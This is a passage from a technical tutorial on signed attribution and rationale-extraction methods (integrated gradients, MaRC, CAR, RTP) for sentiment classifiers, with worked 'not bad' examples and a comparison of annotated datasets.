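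In a photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of or above the camera. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. They had used absolute gradients, so the example doesn't test signs directly, but it shows that pixels can have large gradients without supporting the prediction.

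A sentiment classifier's score can level off too. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports that DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, called "a bad movie" negative with a confidence of 0.9981 and "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" negative with a confidence of 0.9984. The three extra adjectives raised the log-odds only from about 6.3 to 6.4. Where the score is this flat, small irregularities in the network may determine the sign of a word's gradient.

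Brinner and Zarrieß's results fit this account. They turned each word's list of scores into one number in two ways, by taking the norm and by adding the scores with their signs:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, norm | Comprehensiveness, signed sum | Sufficiency, norm | Sufficiency, signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.248 | 0.136 | 0.239 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.274 | 0.528 | 0.122 | 0.048 |

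Keeping the sign improved integrated gradients, nearly doubling its comprehensiveness and bringing its sufficiency closer to zero, but made gradient × input worse on both measures. This is probably because the signs of integrated gradients carried information about the classifier, while many of the signs of gradient × input did not match the effect of removing words. These results come from one classifier and one set of reviews, so the size of the gap may differ for other models.

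### Two correct signs for "not bad"

Some disagreements remain after the tester has fixed the conventions and dealt with misleading gradients. Suppose a classifier's contrast score for short texts is

c = −3b − n + 5bn

where b is 1 if the text contains "bad" and n is 1 if it contains "not". "Bad" alone scores −3 and "not" alone scores −1. Together they score −3 − 1 + 5 = 1, so the model reads "not bad" as mildly positive.

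Integrated gradients starts from a blank text and increases b and n together from 0 to 1. The slope for "bad" is −3 + 5n, which rises from −3 to 2 and averages −0.5. The slope for "not" is −1 + 5b, which rises from −1 to 4 and averages 1.5. The two scores add up to 1, as they should. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives the general rule that integrated gradients splits a term such as 5bn equally between the two features, so "bad" gets −3 + 2.5 and "not" gets −1 + 2.5.

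Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the contrast score from 1 to −1. By this measure "bad" contributes +2 to the positive side, while integrated gradients scores it −0.5.

The method in *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses a different comparison. It places a word or phrase in an otherwise blank input and records the change in output. The paper discusses "very bad" within "not very bad", where "not" changes the effect of the other two words. For the smaller example, the method's formula gives "bad" yet another score, −3.

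| Comparison | "bad" | "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the word to a blank text | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients from a blank text | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Delete the word from the full text | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Every number in the table is correct for its own comparison. "Bad" lowers the contrast score by 3 when it stands alone and raises it by 2 when it follows "not". Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the average of these two effects here. Deletion counts only the second effect. It also credits the full 5-point interaction between "not" and "bad" to each word, so its total is 6, although the text scores only 1.

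Gradient × input gives 2 and 4, the same as deletion, because the formula is linear in each word when the other is held fixed. The disagreement therefore comes entirely from the interaction between the words, not from a misleading gradient.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two disagreeing methods is correct is usually the wrong question, because the methods make different assumptions about what to compare the text with. This fairly describes disagreements over "not bad", but swapped labels and too few integration steps are errors under any assumptions. The purpose can also determine which method to use. Deleting a word shows what would happen if the reviewer had left it out. If the aim is to divide the final score among the words, the method must produce scores that add up to it.

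An annotator looking for evidence of a positive review would probably mark the whole phrase "not bad", and one looking for evidence of a negative review would mark nothing. Deletion comes closer to these annotations because it gives both words positive scores. Integrated gradients would offer "bad" as a counterfactual rationale, which most readers would call a mistake. Brinner and Zarrieß note that the effect of "good" changes completely after "not". They conclude that the rationale should include the surrounding words even when there is no negation, so that readers can see there is none.

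Another solution is to report the interaction separately. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) holds that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the sentiment word, and that a network needs fixing if no such interaction can be detected. Because the blank text scores 0, the interaction in the example is the score of the full phrase minus the scores of the two single words, 1 − (−3) − (−1) = 5. The explanation then gives −3 to "bad", −1 to "not" and 5 to the pair.

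The choice of output can also reverse a sign. "Plot" scores above zero for the positive logit but below zero for the positive probability, and both maps are correct. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call such a feature a weak positive contributor in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*.

When a word's sign is in doubt, running the classifier on four inputs can help separate these cases: the full text, the text without the word, the word alone and a blank text. If adding the word to the blank text raises the score and removing it from the full text lowers the score, the word supports the positive class in both settings, and a negative attribution from gradient × input probably comes from a misleading gradient. If both changes move the score the same way, as they do for "bad" in "not bad", the word's effect depends on context and no single sign describes it fully.

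### The faithfulness violation test

Checking words by hand works for a few texts. To measure how often a method gets the direction wrong across a dataset, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, propose a simple procedure:

1. Run the classifier and note the label it predicts and that label's probability.
2. Compute the map for the predicted label and find the word with the largest absolute score.
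3. Remove that word, run the classifier again and subtract the new probability of the same label from the old one.
4. Count a violation if the word's score and this difference have opposite signs.

The violation rate is the share of texts with a violation. In "great acting but dull plot", "great" has the largest absolute score in the contrast map, 3.0. Removing it lowers the probability of the positive label from 0.62 to 0.08. The difference is positive, like the score, so the map passes. A reversed map would give "great" a score of −3.0 and fail. With two classes, testing the mirrored map for the other label gives the same result, because the score and the difference both change sign.

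Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight controlling how much it feeds into a network's later calculations. The weights add up to one and cannot be negative. They do not show which label a word favours, although people often read them as importance scores. If a model gave "dull" the largest weight in the running example, the test would record a violation, because removing "dull" raises the probability of the predicted positive label from 0.62 to 0.95.

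The study covered nine methods, nine datasets and six tasks. Three of the methods were raw attention, attention weights multiplied by their gradients, and attention weights multiplied by the size of the word's internal representation. Four others apply only to transformers, the type of network that includes BERT. The last two were gradient × input and integrated gradients. The researchers removed words by cutting them out, setting their attention weights to zero and replacing them with a mask token, then averaged the results across the three techniques.

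Two of the datasets were for sentiment: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and Yelp reviews, each with five levels from most negative to most positive. The sentiment classifiers were older kinds of network (LSTMs and CNNs) with an added attention layer. On Yelp, the rates were:

| Score on Yelp | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 0.15 |
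| Attention × gradient | 0.02 |

Because raw attention is never negative, its rate of about 31% is the share of cases in which removing the word with the most attention made the model more confident in its prediction. One Yelp review in the paper, which the model labels negative, mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". Raw attention gives the two phrases the same sign, although they push the prediction in opposite directions.

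Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the missing sign. The second row of the table supports this, since adding only the sign of the gradient halves the rate. But the third row shows an equally large improvement from using the absolute gradient, which adds no sign and can only change which word ranks first. Raw attention on Yelp thus seems to fail both because it can't show direction and because its top-ranked word often doesn't support the prediction. Fixing both problems lowers the rate to 0.02.

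For SST, the paper gives its rates in charts rather than as printed figures. In a separate experiment on SST and Yelp, the researchers added more layers to the networks, and violations became more common for almost every method. The averages over all datasets show a similar contrast between simpler models and transformers:

| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
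| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Gradient × input | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | not applicable | 0.212 |

On transformers, gradient × input did worse than random scores, and integrated gradients did only slightly better than random. These models answered questions about images, so the figures do not give the violation rate for a BERT sentiment classifier. They are still a good reason not to assume that the 0.02 from Yelp applies to BERT, since it came from much simpler networks.

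Liu and colleagues found that four other common measures, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, gave nearly the same results for explanations with many violations as for those with few. In the transformer averages, raw attention had almost the same sufficiency as attention × gradient (0.150 and 0.145), although its violation rate was much higher. The researchers suggest that removing or keeping many words at once, as these measures do, can hide a wrong sign on the top word.

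### What a test of one word misses

The violation test checks only the word with the largest absolute score. In the integrated gradients map of "not bad", that word is "not", with 1.5. Removing it lowers the contrast score from 1 to −3, and the probability of the positive label from 0.73 to 0.05. This drop matches the word's positive score, so the map passes. The test doesn't check "bad", which has a score of −0.5 even though deleting it also lowers the contrast score.

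The test can also fail a map that contains no error. Suppose the interaction in the example were weaker, so that c = −3b − n + 3.5bn. The phrase would then score −0.5, and the model would label it negative. Integrated gradients would give "bad" −1.25 and "not" 0.75, so "bad" would be the top word and count as evidence for the negative label. Yet deleting "bad" would lower the contrast score to −1, making the model more confident that the text is negative. The test would count this as a violation, although the two results differ only because integrated gradients averages over a path while the test deletes a word. The violation rate therefore measures how often a map disagrees with deletion, and some of that disagreement may come from interactions between words.

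The check also ignores how far the probability drops, so a drop of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.5. A drop of exactly zero counts as a pass. With a confident classifier, many verdicts could depend on tiny changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that changes in confidence are an imperfect guide, partly because removing words creates unnatural texts. They averaged over three kinds of removal to reduce this problem.

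Someone testing both sides of a decision can, with little extra work, test two words per text instead of one: the word with the highest positive score and the word with the most negative score. They can then report a separate violation rate for each. In the running example, removing "great" should lower the probability of the positive label and removing "dull" should raise it. A single rate based on the largest absolute score could easily hide poor performance on the counterfactual side when a method does well on the factual side. They can also report how the two rates change when they leave out words whose removal barely affects the output.

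Not every negative score is counter-evidence. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* examined integrated gradients scores for 2.44 million tokens in prompts to language models. About half were negative, and the largest negative scores belonged overwhelmingly to punctuation, formatting and words such as "the" and "of". But Cai and colleagues warn against dismissing negative scores as noise. They argue that in image classification, features with large negative scores often carry considerable information about the true class, because classes share features. A comma and the word "dull" should therefore be read differently even if both score −0.4, and deleting each one is a quick way to check whether it matters to the classifier.

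*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) proposes dual-polarity precision, which scores the two signs separately across a whole map. It applies to images in which experts have marked the evidence for a label, and it averages the share of positive scores that falls inside the marked area and the share of negative scores that falls outside it. If an annotator marked all of "not bad" as positive evidence, the integrated gradients map would get 1 for its positive scores and 0 for its negative ones, giving 0.5. The measure would thus pick up the negative score on "bad" that the violation test ignores. But it compares the map with people's judgement, so a low figure could also mean that the model treats the phrase differently from the annotator.

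*TRACE* also compares signs with the correct answer, and its results show why the model's own answer matters too. When the question was about the order of sounds and the correct answer was "yes", the net score on the relevant sound was 0.166 if the model answered correctly and −0.026 if it did not. When the correct answer was "no", the score was −0.051 if the model answered correctly and 0.112 if it did not. In all four cases, the sign matched the model's answer. A tester who looked only at the correct answer would have mistaken −0.026 and 0.112 for sign errors, though they may accurately reflect the model's wrong answers.

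A check against the model's behaviour can also cover every word. Explanation infidelity, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, uses the map to predict how much the output will change when parts of the input change, then averages the squared errors. Lower is better, and a wrong sign usually makes the error larger. For "not bad", removing one word at a time gives the integrated gradients map an infidelity of 6.25, because its prediction is off by 2.5 for each word. The deletion map scores 0. If the tester removes both words together, integrated gradients correctly predicts a fall of 1, while the deletion map predicts a fall of 6 and gets an infidelity of 25. Which map looks more faithful depends on which words the tester removes, so a report on signs should state that choice along with the result.

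## Methods that search for the evidence for a given class

A signed map of the contrast score gives the evidence for both sides of a decision in one calculation, so an error on one side reappears on the other. Other methods look for each class's evidence separately, either by searching a text for words that make a classifier favour the class or by training a network to pick them out. Chang and colleagues give a reason to expect this to help on the counterfactual side. A gradient describes the classifier only near the text as written and can be very inaccurate for a class that the text is far from. A search can test versions that differ more from the original, for example by blanking out all the praise in a favourable review and running the classifier on the rest.

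### MaRC: a separate search for each text and class

Brinner and Zarrieß first published MaRC in 2023. It takes a trained classifier, which it leaves unchanged, a text and a class k. Each word gets a mask value λ between 0 and 1, which blends the word's embedding x with an uninformative embedding b:

x_keep = λ · x + (1 − λ) · b

x_rest = (1 − λ) · x + λ · b

A mask value of 1 puts the word in the rationale, and a value of 0 leaves it in the remainder. For BERT, b is the embedding of the padding token that fills up short texts, which the model learns to ignore during training. MaRC then adjusts the mask values to minimise

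−log p_k(x_keep) + log p_k(x_rest) + sparsity term + smoothness term

This sum falls when the class becomes more probable given the rationale or less probable given the remainder. The sparsity term is the square of the average mask value, multiplied by a constant that Brinner and Zarrieß set to 1 for film reviews.

In "great acting but dull plot", a search for negative evidence could keep these words (leaving out the smoothness term and keeping or dropping whole words):

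| Words kept | −log p_neg of the rationale | log p_neg of the remainder | Sparsity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | −0.97 | 0 | −0.28 |
| dull | 0.08 | −3.05 | 0.04 | −2.93 |
| dull plot | 0.07 | −3.24 | 0.16 | −3.01 |

"Dull plot" has the lowest total of any selection. Without the remainder column, "dull" would win by 0.12 to 0.23, because that word alone makes the classifier nearly certain and "plot" adds little. The remainder term is there to make the search collect all the evidence for the class instead of the smallest sufficient piece. The same search for the positive class returns "great acting".

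In a linear classifier, this search only sorts words by the sign of their contrast contributions and drops the weakest, so it finds nothing that a contrast map would miss. It can find something different when words interact. For the classifier that reads "not bad" as mildly positive, the search for negative evidence has four options:

| Words kept | p_neg of the rationale | p_neg of the remainder | Total before sparsity |
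|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.62 |
| bad | 0.95 | 0.73 | −0.26 |
| not | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| not bad | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

For the negative class, the best option is to keep nothing from "not bad", as an annotator would. A search that only made the rationale convincing would return "bad", but the remainder term prevents this because removing "bad" leaves "not", which this classifier scores as more negative than "not bad". The search does worse for the positive class. It returns only "not", because the remaining "bad" is strongly negative.

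The smoothness term discourages such splits. MaRC doesn't set the mask values directly. It gives each word i a weight w_i and a width σ_i, and calculates the mask value of word j from the weights around it:

λ_j = sigmoid(Σ_i w_i · exp(−d(i, j)²/σ_i))

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two words. With a width of 2, the starting value, a word passes 61% of its weight to its immediate neighbours and 14% to the words beyond them. With a width of 10, the figures are 90% and 67%. The smoothness term rewards large widths, which produces connected phrases, but the search can still choose a sharp boundary if the other terms favour one. In a text that switches quickly between praise and criticism, this preference could pull some of the praise into the negative rationale.

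A network can behave unpredictably on partly blanked embeddings because it was not trained on such inputs. Brinner and Zarrieß reduce this problem by adding random noise to both blends and randomly setting some mask values to 0 or 1 at each step. They chose these and other settings based on how coherent the resulting explanations looked, so human judgement shaped the method before they tested it.

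Each search runs the classifier hundreds of times. With BERT, a search can take two to three minutes per text, and a tester who wants evidence for both sides has to search twice. Explaining 200 reviews for both classes would take roughly 13 to 20 hours on similar hardware. Reviews that exceed BERT's limit of 510 tokens need a separate mask for each overlapping segment.

MaRC can search for evidence for any class, but Brinner and Zarrieß's film-review experiments used only the true label. Namazov and colleagues used the predicted label because the true label is unavailable once a classifier is deployed. The two labels are the same in a correctly classified review, so neither choice tests whether a method can find evidence for the opposite class.

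### Words that indicate only this class, or every word that indicates it

The scoring function determines what kind of evidence MaRC finds. One option is the log-probability of the class, which rises when the text supports that class more than the others. The search then returns what Brinner and Zarrieß call class-discriminative information, meaning words that indicate only this class. They also describe using the log of the sigmoid of the class's logit. This score ignores the other logits, so the search returns class-indicative information, meaning every word that supports the class, including words that also support other classes.

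The word "acting", for example, adds 0.4 to the negative logit and 0.6 to the positive one. Adding it to the negative rationale "dull plot" raises the sigmoid of the negative logit from 0.89 to 0.92, which favors including it when searching for class-indicative words. But it also lowers the probability of the negative class from 0.94 to 0.92, which favors leaving it out when searching for class-discriminative words.

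In an image classification example from Brinner and Zarrieß, using the probability made MaRC highlight only an animal's head and tail, which the network used to distinguish the animal's class from others. With a mixture of 90% sigmoid and 10% probability, MaRC highlighted every part of the animal that indicated its class, except parts that strongly indicated another class.

For a two-class sentiment decision, the probability is the safer choice. This is because a search for class-indicative words, like a map of a single logit, can pick words that raise both logits equally and so have no effect on the decision.

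### POST-EXP: learning to select words for a fixed classifier

A trained network can replace the separate search for each text. Chang and colleagues built such a method, POST-EXP, as a baseline for their own. They trained a classifier on full reviews, froze it, and then trained two selectors, networks that read a text and decide which words to keep (the papers usually call them generators). One selector learned to raise the frozen classifier's positive logit and the other its negative logit. Penalties controlled how many words the selectors kept and how scattered those words were.

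The selectors need no labels, so Chang and colleagues trained them directly on the reviews they wanted to explain. POST-EXP therefore still searches over particular texts, but it can use patterns found in some reviews to explain others.

Because POST-EXP raises a single class's logit, it looks for words that indicate that class. In the running example, the best three-word selection for the negative class is "acting", "dull" and "plot". POST-EXP also has no remainder term, so only the logit favors including more evidence. A logit has no upper limit, whereas the log-probability in MaRC levels off once the class is nearly certain, so POST-EXP may keep adding weak evidence for as long as the length penalty allows.

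### Collusion between selector and predictor

In POST-EXP, the classifier can't adapt to the selectors. Many other methods train a selector together with a predictor that sees only the selected words, and optimize both so that the predictor gets the label right. This is meant to produce a model that bases its decisions on words the user can see. But the selector can also learn to signal the label through its choice of words, so that the predictor gets the label right even when those words aren't evidence for it.

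*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this failure degeneration and gives a simple example. The selector keeps only the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, so the predictor can read the label from the word's position. The rationale is short and sufficient for a perfect prediction, but it doesn't explain why the text has that label. The selector could do the same with punctuation by keeping a full stop for one class and a comma for the other.

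Giving the selector the label to justify makes such codes easier to learn. The paper tested this on short beer reviews about appearance, using rationales of about eight words. When the selector received a predicted label, the predictor was right 87.0% of the time, almost the same as a model that read the full text. But a separate predictor trained only on the unselected words was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 83.1% when the words had been selected at random. The selector had evidently left out most of the useful evidence.

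The paper addresses this by adding a complement predictor, a third network that learns to guess the label from the unselected words. Training rewards the selector when this network does badly. This lowered accuracy on the unselected words to 73.6%, while accuracy on the rationales fell only slightly, to 85.3%. MaRC's remainder term applies the same idea to a fixed classifier.

A predictor may learn from meaningless selections even when the selector does not encode the label in them. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment. The first predictor also did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental patterns.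 In normal training, a selector could then learn to supply more of those patterns.

This matters for two-sided explanations because each selector is assigned a fixed class to support. If the negative selector always kept commas and the positive selector always kept full stops, a predictor trained with these selectors could identify the intended class every time.

### CAR: a contest for each class

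Chang and colleagues developed class-wise adversarial rationalization (CAR) to find evidence for both labels without such codes. CAR trains three networks for each class. For the negative class, a factual selector picks words from negative reviews and a counterfactual selector picks words from positive reviews. A discriminator takes each selection and estimates the probability that it came from the factual selector. Both selectors learn to raise this estimate, while the discriminator learns to tell their selections apart. The networks for the positive class work the same way, with the reviews swapped. Training requires review labels but no annotated rationales.

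Chang and colleagues explain why this should work with a simplified model in which a review is just a set of words. Suppose words occur in these invented proportions of reviews:

| Word or mark | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 30% | 10% |
| great | 15% | 40% |
| comma | 95% | 95% |

A selector can pick a word only from texts that contain it. The counterfactual selector does best by picking each word as often as the factual selector does, as far as this limit allows. If the factual selector for the negative class picks "dull" whenever it appears, it picks the word in 30% of negative reviews, but the counterfactual selector can pick it in only 10% of positive ones. With equal numbers of reviews in each class, 75% of the selections of "dull" then come from negative reviews, and the discriminator can learn this.

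If the factual selector picks "great" or uses commas as a code instead of picking negative words, the counterfactual selector can pick the same tokens at exactly the same rate, so the discriminator can't do better than 50%. The factual selector therefore gains only from words that are more common in negative reviews, and the counterfactual selector has to pick the same words to imitate it. Both end up choosing negative words, the factual selector from negative reviews and the counterfactual selector from positive ones.

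The proof assumes that words occur independently within each class, that each selector chooses words independently, and that the discriminator is as good as possible. The first assumption does not hold for real reviews. "Bad" is probably more common in negative reviews, so by this argument a selector would tend to pick it as negative evidence even from "not bad". Chang and colleagues warned the readers in their human study that a selection might hide the "not". They also extended CAR to more than two classes, but offered no guarantee for that case.

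The networks trained in practice share many of their parameters and read words in order, so they can use some context. Each class has a single selector, which receives the review's label as an extra input and switches between factual and counterfactual modes.

CAR explains a new review without its label, so it runs both classes' selectors in factual mode. Chang and colleagues justify this with the theoretical result that both modes choose the same words, and they prefer factual mode because it was trained on more of those words. But to find negative evidence in a positive review, CAR then runs the negative class's selector as if the review were negative. If a predicted label is available, the tester can use counterfactual mode for the other class instead.

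### RTP: one classifier with a mask for each class

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) later combined MaRC's objective with a trained selector. Its rationalized transformer predictor (RTP) is a single network that outputs the class probabilities and a separate mask for each class in one forward pass.

In each training step, the network first learns to classify the full text, as an ordinary classifier would. It then uses the mask for the true class to make a rationale and a remainder, blending embeddings as MaRC does, and classifies both. Training rewards the mask when the rationale leads to the correct label and the remainder gives that label a low probability. Lowering the remainder's probability below a set level brings no extra reward.

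Brinner and Zarrieß don't train the classifier to do better on the masked texts, so it can't learn a code from them, which is how collusion usually arises. They argue that the masks therefore explain the classification rather than determine it. They also say that CAR solves only part of this problem.

Training on many texts may also produce cleaner masks than searching each text separately. A search on one text can select spans because of a quirk in the classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß suggest that such quirks differ from text to text and largely cancel out in RTP's training, while the useful patterns recur.

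But RTP's losses for the rationale and remainder cover only the true labels, so the model learns which words to keep in the negative mask from negative reviews alone. On positive reviews, the negative mask gets only the smoothness term and a weaker sparsity term, which pushes it to keep fewer words. For an average mask value of 0.2, the sparsity penalty is 0.0022 for the wrong class and 0.0082 for the true class, before both are multiplied by the same weight. Brinner and Zarrieß chose the weaker penalty because no signal forces words into the masks for incorrect classes.

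The negative mask's behaviour on a positive review therefore depends on how the network generalises. The network may recognise "dull plot" from similar phrases in negative reviews. But because its input is the whole text, it could also learn to leave the negative mask empty whenever the review is positive, which would fully satisfy the sparsity term. An empty counterfactual rationale from RTP is therefore weak evidence that a review contains no criticism.

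Brinner and Zarrieß tested the separate masks partly on scientific abstracts that could have several correct labels, so several masks could receive full training on the same text. The film reviews they used each have one correct label, and they describe class-wise rationales as irrelevant there. These experiments support using RTP to explain correct labels, but they leave its counterfactual masks largely untested.

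A developer could add the missing losses for the opposite class. But if the classifier is confident that a review is positive, the words outside the mask would already give the negative label a low probability, even if the mask were empty. The mask would then be trained only to select words that make the classifier answer "negative", whether or not the review contained real criticism.

### What each method explains

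These methods answer different questions, although they all return highlighted words:

| Method | What it explains | What determines the words for a class | Work for a new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | An existing classifier | The class's probability in the rationale and the remainder | Hundreds of classifier runs per class |
| POST-EXP | An existing classifier | The class's logit in the rationale | Training the selectors on the texts to be explained |
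| CAR | How words relate to labels in the training data | The discriminator's estimate | One selector run per class |
| RTP | Its own classifier | The class's probability in the rationale and the remainder, for true labels only | One run for all classes |

MaRC and POST-EXP can explain a classifier that is already in use. RTP requires training a new classifier, and its masks may not reflect how the old one makes decisions. CAR's selectors learn which words distinguish positive from negative reviews without using any sentiment classifier. Chang and colleagues suggest using CAR to explain a black-box model by treating the model's prediction as the label. But the prediction only determines which selector mode to use, so CAR could still highlight words that the model ignores.

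### Finding evidence that isn't there

A search for negative evidence in an entirely favourable review should return nothing. MaRC's objective allows this. For the phrase "great acting", where both words favour the positive class, its best negative rationale is empty. But other parts of these methods can make a search return words anyway.

One cause is CAR's length penalty, which rises when selections are, on average, shorter or longer than the target. Chang and colleagues describe a beer review in which the counterfactual selector picked passages outside the annotated evidence to avoid this penalty. The target was 10% of the words, regardless of how much of the review was critical.

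Converting scores to a rationale can have the same effect. Brinner and Zarrieß decided how many words to keep from each map by taking a weighted average of the shares that annotators had marked in other reviews. This average is above zero even if every mask value is tiny. The procedure suits the true label, which nearly always has some evidence, but for the other label it would turn an almost empty mask into a rationale.

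A search can also find seemingly strong evidence for a class by combining words that are each very weak evidence. In a 100-word plot summary where half the words have a contrast contribution of 0.1 and half have −0.1, the full text is balanced, with a probability of 0.50 for each class. If a search keeps 20 of the negative words, their contrast score is −2 and the negative class has a probability of 0.88, while the other 80 words give it 0.12. This selection scores well on both of MaRC's main terms, and a search for positive evidence could do equally well. A preference for connected phrases makes this harder because the selected words would have to be close together.

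A high probability for the rationale therefore doesn't show that its side is strong in the full text. For "great acting but dull plot", the model gives the positive class a probability of 0.96 from the positive rationale alone, and the negative class 0.94 from the negative rationale alone. From the full text, it gives them 0.62 and 0.38. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves a general version of this point. An attribution method that depends on the predicted class can leak that class into the explanation by leaving out features that don't support it, which makes the class look more likely than it is.

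Liu and colleagues use nearly the same search for the opposite purpose. During training, they add an attacker that selects words from each text to make the predictor give the wrong label. They treat these words as meaningless patterns and train the predictor to give all classes equal probability when it receives them as input. For a positive review, the attacker selects words that make the predictor output "negative", as a counterfactual selector does.

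Their analysis assumes that each text contains one real rationale, for its own label, together with patterns unrelated to any label. A mixed review doesn't fit this assumption. In "great acting but dull plot", the attacker could find "dull plot", and training would then teach the predictor to ignore real criticism. In a wholly favourable review, the attacker could find only accidental patterns, and a method that presented them as a counterfactual rationale would be wrong. A tester can estimate how often this happens by running the same search on reviews that contain no criticism.

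## Scoring both sides against human annotations

An attribution map can have the right signs and still highlight words that no reader would call evidence, so researchers compare a method's rationales with passages that people have marked as evidence. When the test covers both sides of a decision, the choice of dataset matters more than the choice of metric, because most annotators have marked only the evidence for a text's true label.

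### Which side the annotators marked

Several studies use a set of 2,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, for which Omar Zaidan and colleagues published annotations in 2007. Their annotators marked passages that supported the label but were not told to mark all of them. So for *ERASER*, a benchmark built from seven annotated datasets, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) hired people to mark all the supporting evidence in the test reviews. Brinner and Zarrieß report that the share of words marked rose from 7.2% to 31.4%. With the older annotations, a method could lose points for finding praise that the annotator had not marked.

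Even the fuller annotations mark only the evidence that supports a review's overall sentiment. If a positive review calls the plot dull, the annotator leaves "dull" unmarked, just like neutral words such as "the" and "of". We can therefore use these reviews to test whether a method finds praise in positive reviews and criticism in negative ones, but not whether it finds the criticism in a positive review.

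About 1,000 of the beer reviews come with annotations, but Chang and colleagues explain that these record which aspect of the beer each sentence discusses, so a sentence praising the aroma gets the same mark as one criticising it. The set also has 923 positive reviews of appearance and only 13 negative ones. The hotel reviews in the same study are better balanced, with about 100 positive and 100 negative reviews for each aspect, and their annotations mark the reasons for the guest's rating. Neither set has annotations for the counterfactual side.

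To get annotations for both sides, Chang and colleagues looked for Amazon reviews with the headings "pros:" and "cons:" and counted the first 100 tokens after each heading as evidence for that side. This gave them 100 annotated book reviews and 312 electronics reviews without anyone having to read them. The annotations are crude. Everything under "pros:" counts as positive evidence, including words such as "and", and if the praise is shorter than 100 tokens, a literal reading of the rule would count some of the criticism as praise. Writers who use these headings also keep praise and criticism apart, which makes the two easier to separate than in a phrase like "great acting but dull plot".

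The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is another possible source. People rated the sentiment of every phrase in its short film-review excerpts, so the positive and negative phrases could serve as evidence for the two labels. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, converted these ratings into a single rationale per text. A tester who wanted a rationale for each label would need a rule for nested phrases, since "bad" and "not bad" have separate ratings. Using the larger phrase's rating would avoid marking the "bad" in "not bad" as criticism.

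| Dataset | What the annotations mark | Side covered |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2007 | Some of the evidence for the label | Factual |
| Film reviews, ERASER test set | All the evidence for the label | Factual |
| Beer reviews | Sentences about one aspect | A topic, with either sentiment |
| Hotel reviews | Reasons for the rating | Factual |
| Amazon reviews | Text under "pros:" and "cons:" | Both |
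| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | The sentiment of every phrase | Both, after sorting by sign |

Eberle and colleagues asked annotators to compare two occupations, but the annotations mark evidence for only one of them. They used 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. In one version of the task, annotators marked the words that showed why the text described someone as, say, a surgeon. In the other, they marked the words that showed why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. With the contrastive question, they marked about four words instead of eight. In one biography of a surgeon, they left out "medical degree", which fits a physician equally well.

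In both versions, annotators are still looking for evidence for the true occupation. The equivalent question for the running example, "why positive rather than negative?", might lead people to mark "great" and skip "acting", but it would give them no reason to mark "dull plot". To get counterfactual evidence, the tester has to ask directly which words would support a negative label.

Testing both sides on ordinary prose will probably require collecting such annotations. It would be sensible to give the two questions to different people, because one person might treat the second answer as whatever the first left out. Annotators should also be free to mark nothing, since a purely favourable review has no evidence for the negative label and the tester needs to identify such reviews.

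### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measures count words. Precision is the share of the selected words that people marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the method selected. Token F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Average precision uses the whole ranking, so the tester doesn't have to choose how many words to select. The tester goes down the list from the highest score, notes the precision at each marked word, and averages these values. If a long text is ranked at random, the result is close to the share of words that people marked. Average precision is one way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as more of the list is included.

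Span F1 measures how well a method finds whole phrases. To compare a phrase the method selected with one an annotator marked, the tester divides the number of words they share by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. DeYoung and colleagues count a match when the result is above 0.5, then calculate F1 from the matched phrases.

In "great acting but dull plot", suppose people mark "great acting" as positive evidence and "dull plot" as negative evidence. The contrast scores are 3.0 for "great", 0.2 for "acting", 0 for "but", −2.5 for "dull" and −0.2 for "plot". Selecting the top two words for each class gives these results:

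| Measure | Signed, positive side | Signed, negative side | Absolute, positive side | Absolute, negative side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Span F1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The signed scores recover both phrases exactly. The absolute scores select both "great" and "dull" for each class, so half of each selection is right. Span F1 drops to zero because "great" covers only half of "great acting", and a match requires more than half.

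The absolute map has higher average precision on the positive side because "great" outranks "dull". The same should happen in many correctly labelled reviews, where the strongest evidence usually supports the true label. A benchmark that covers only the factual side therefore tends to overrate methods that ignore the sign.

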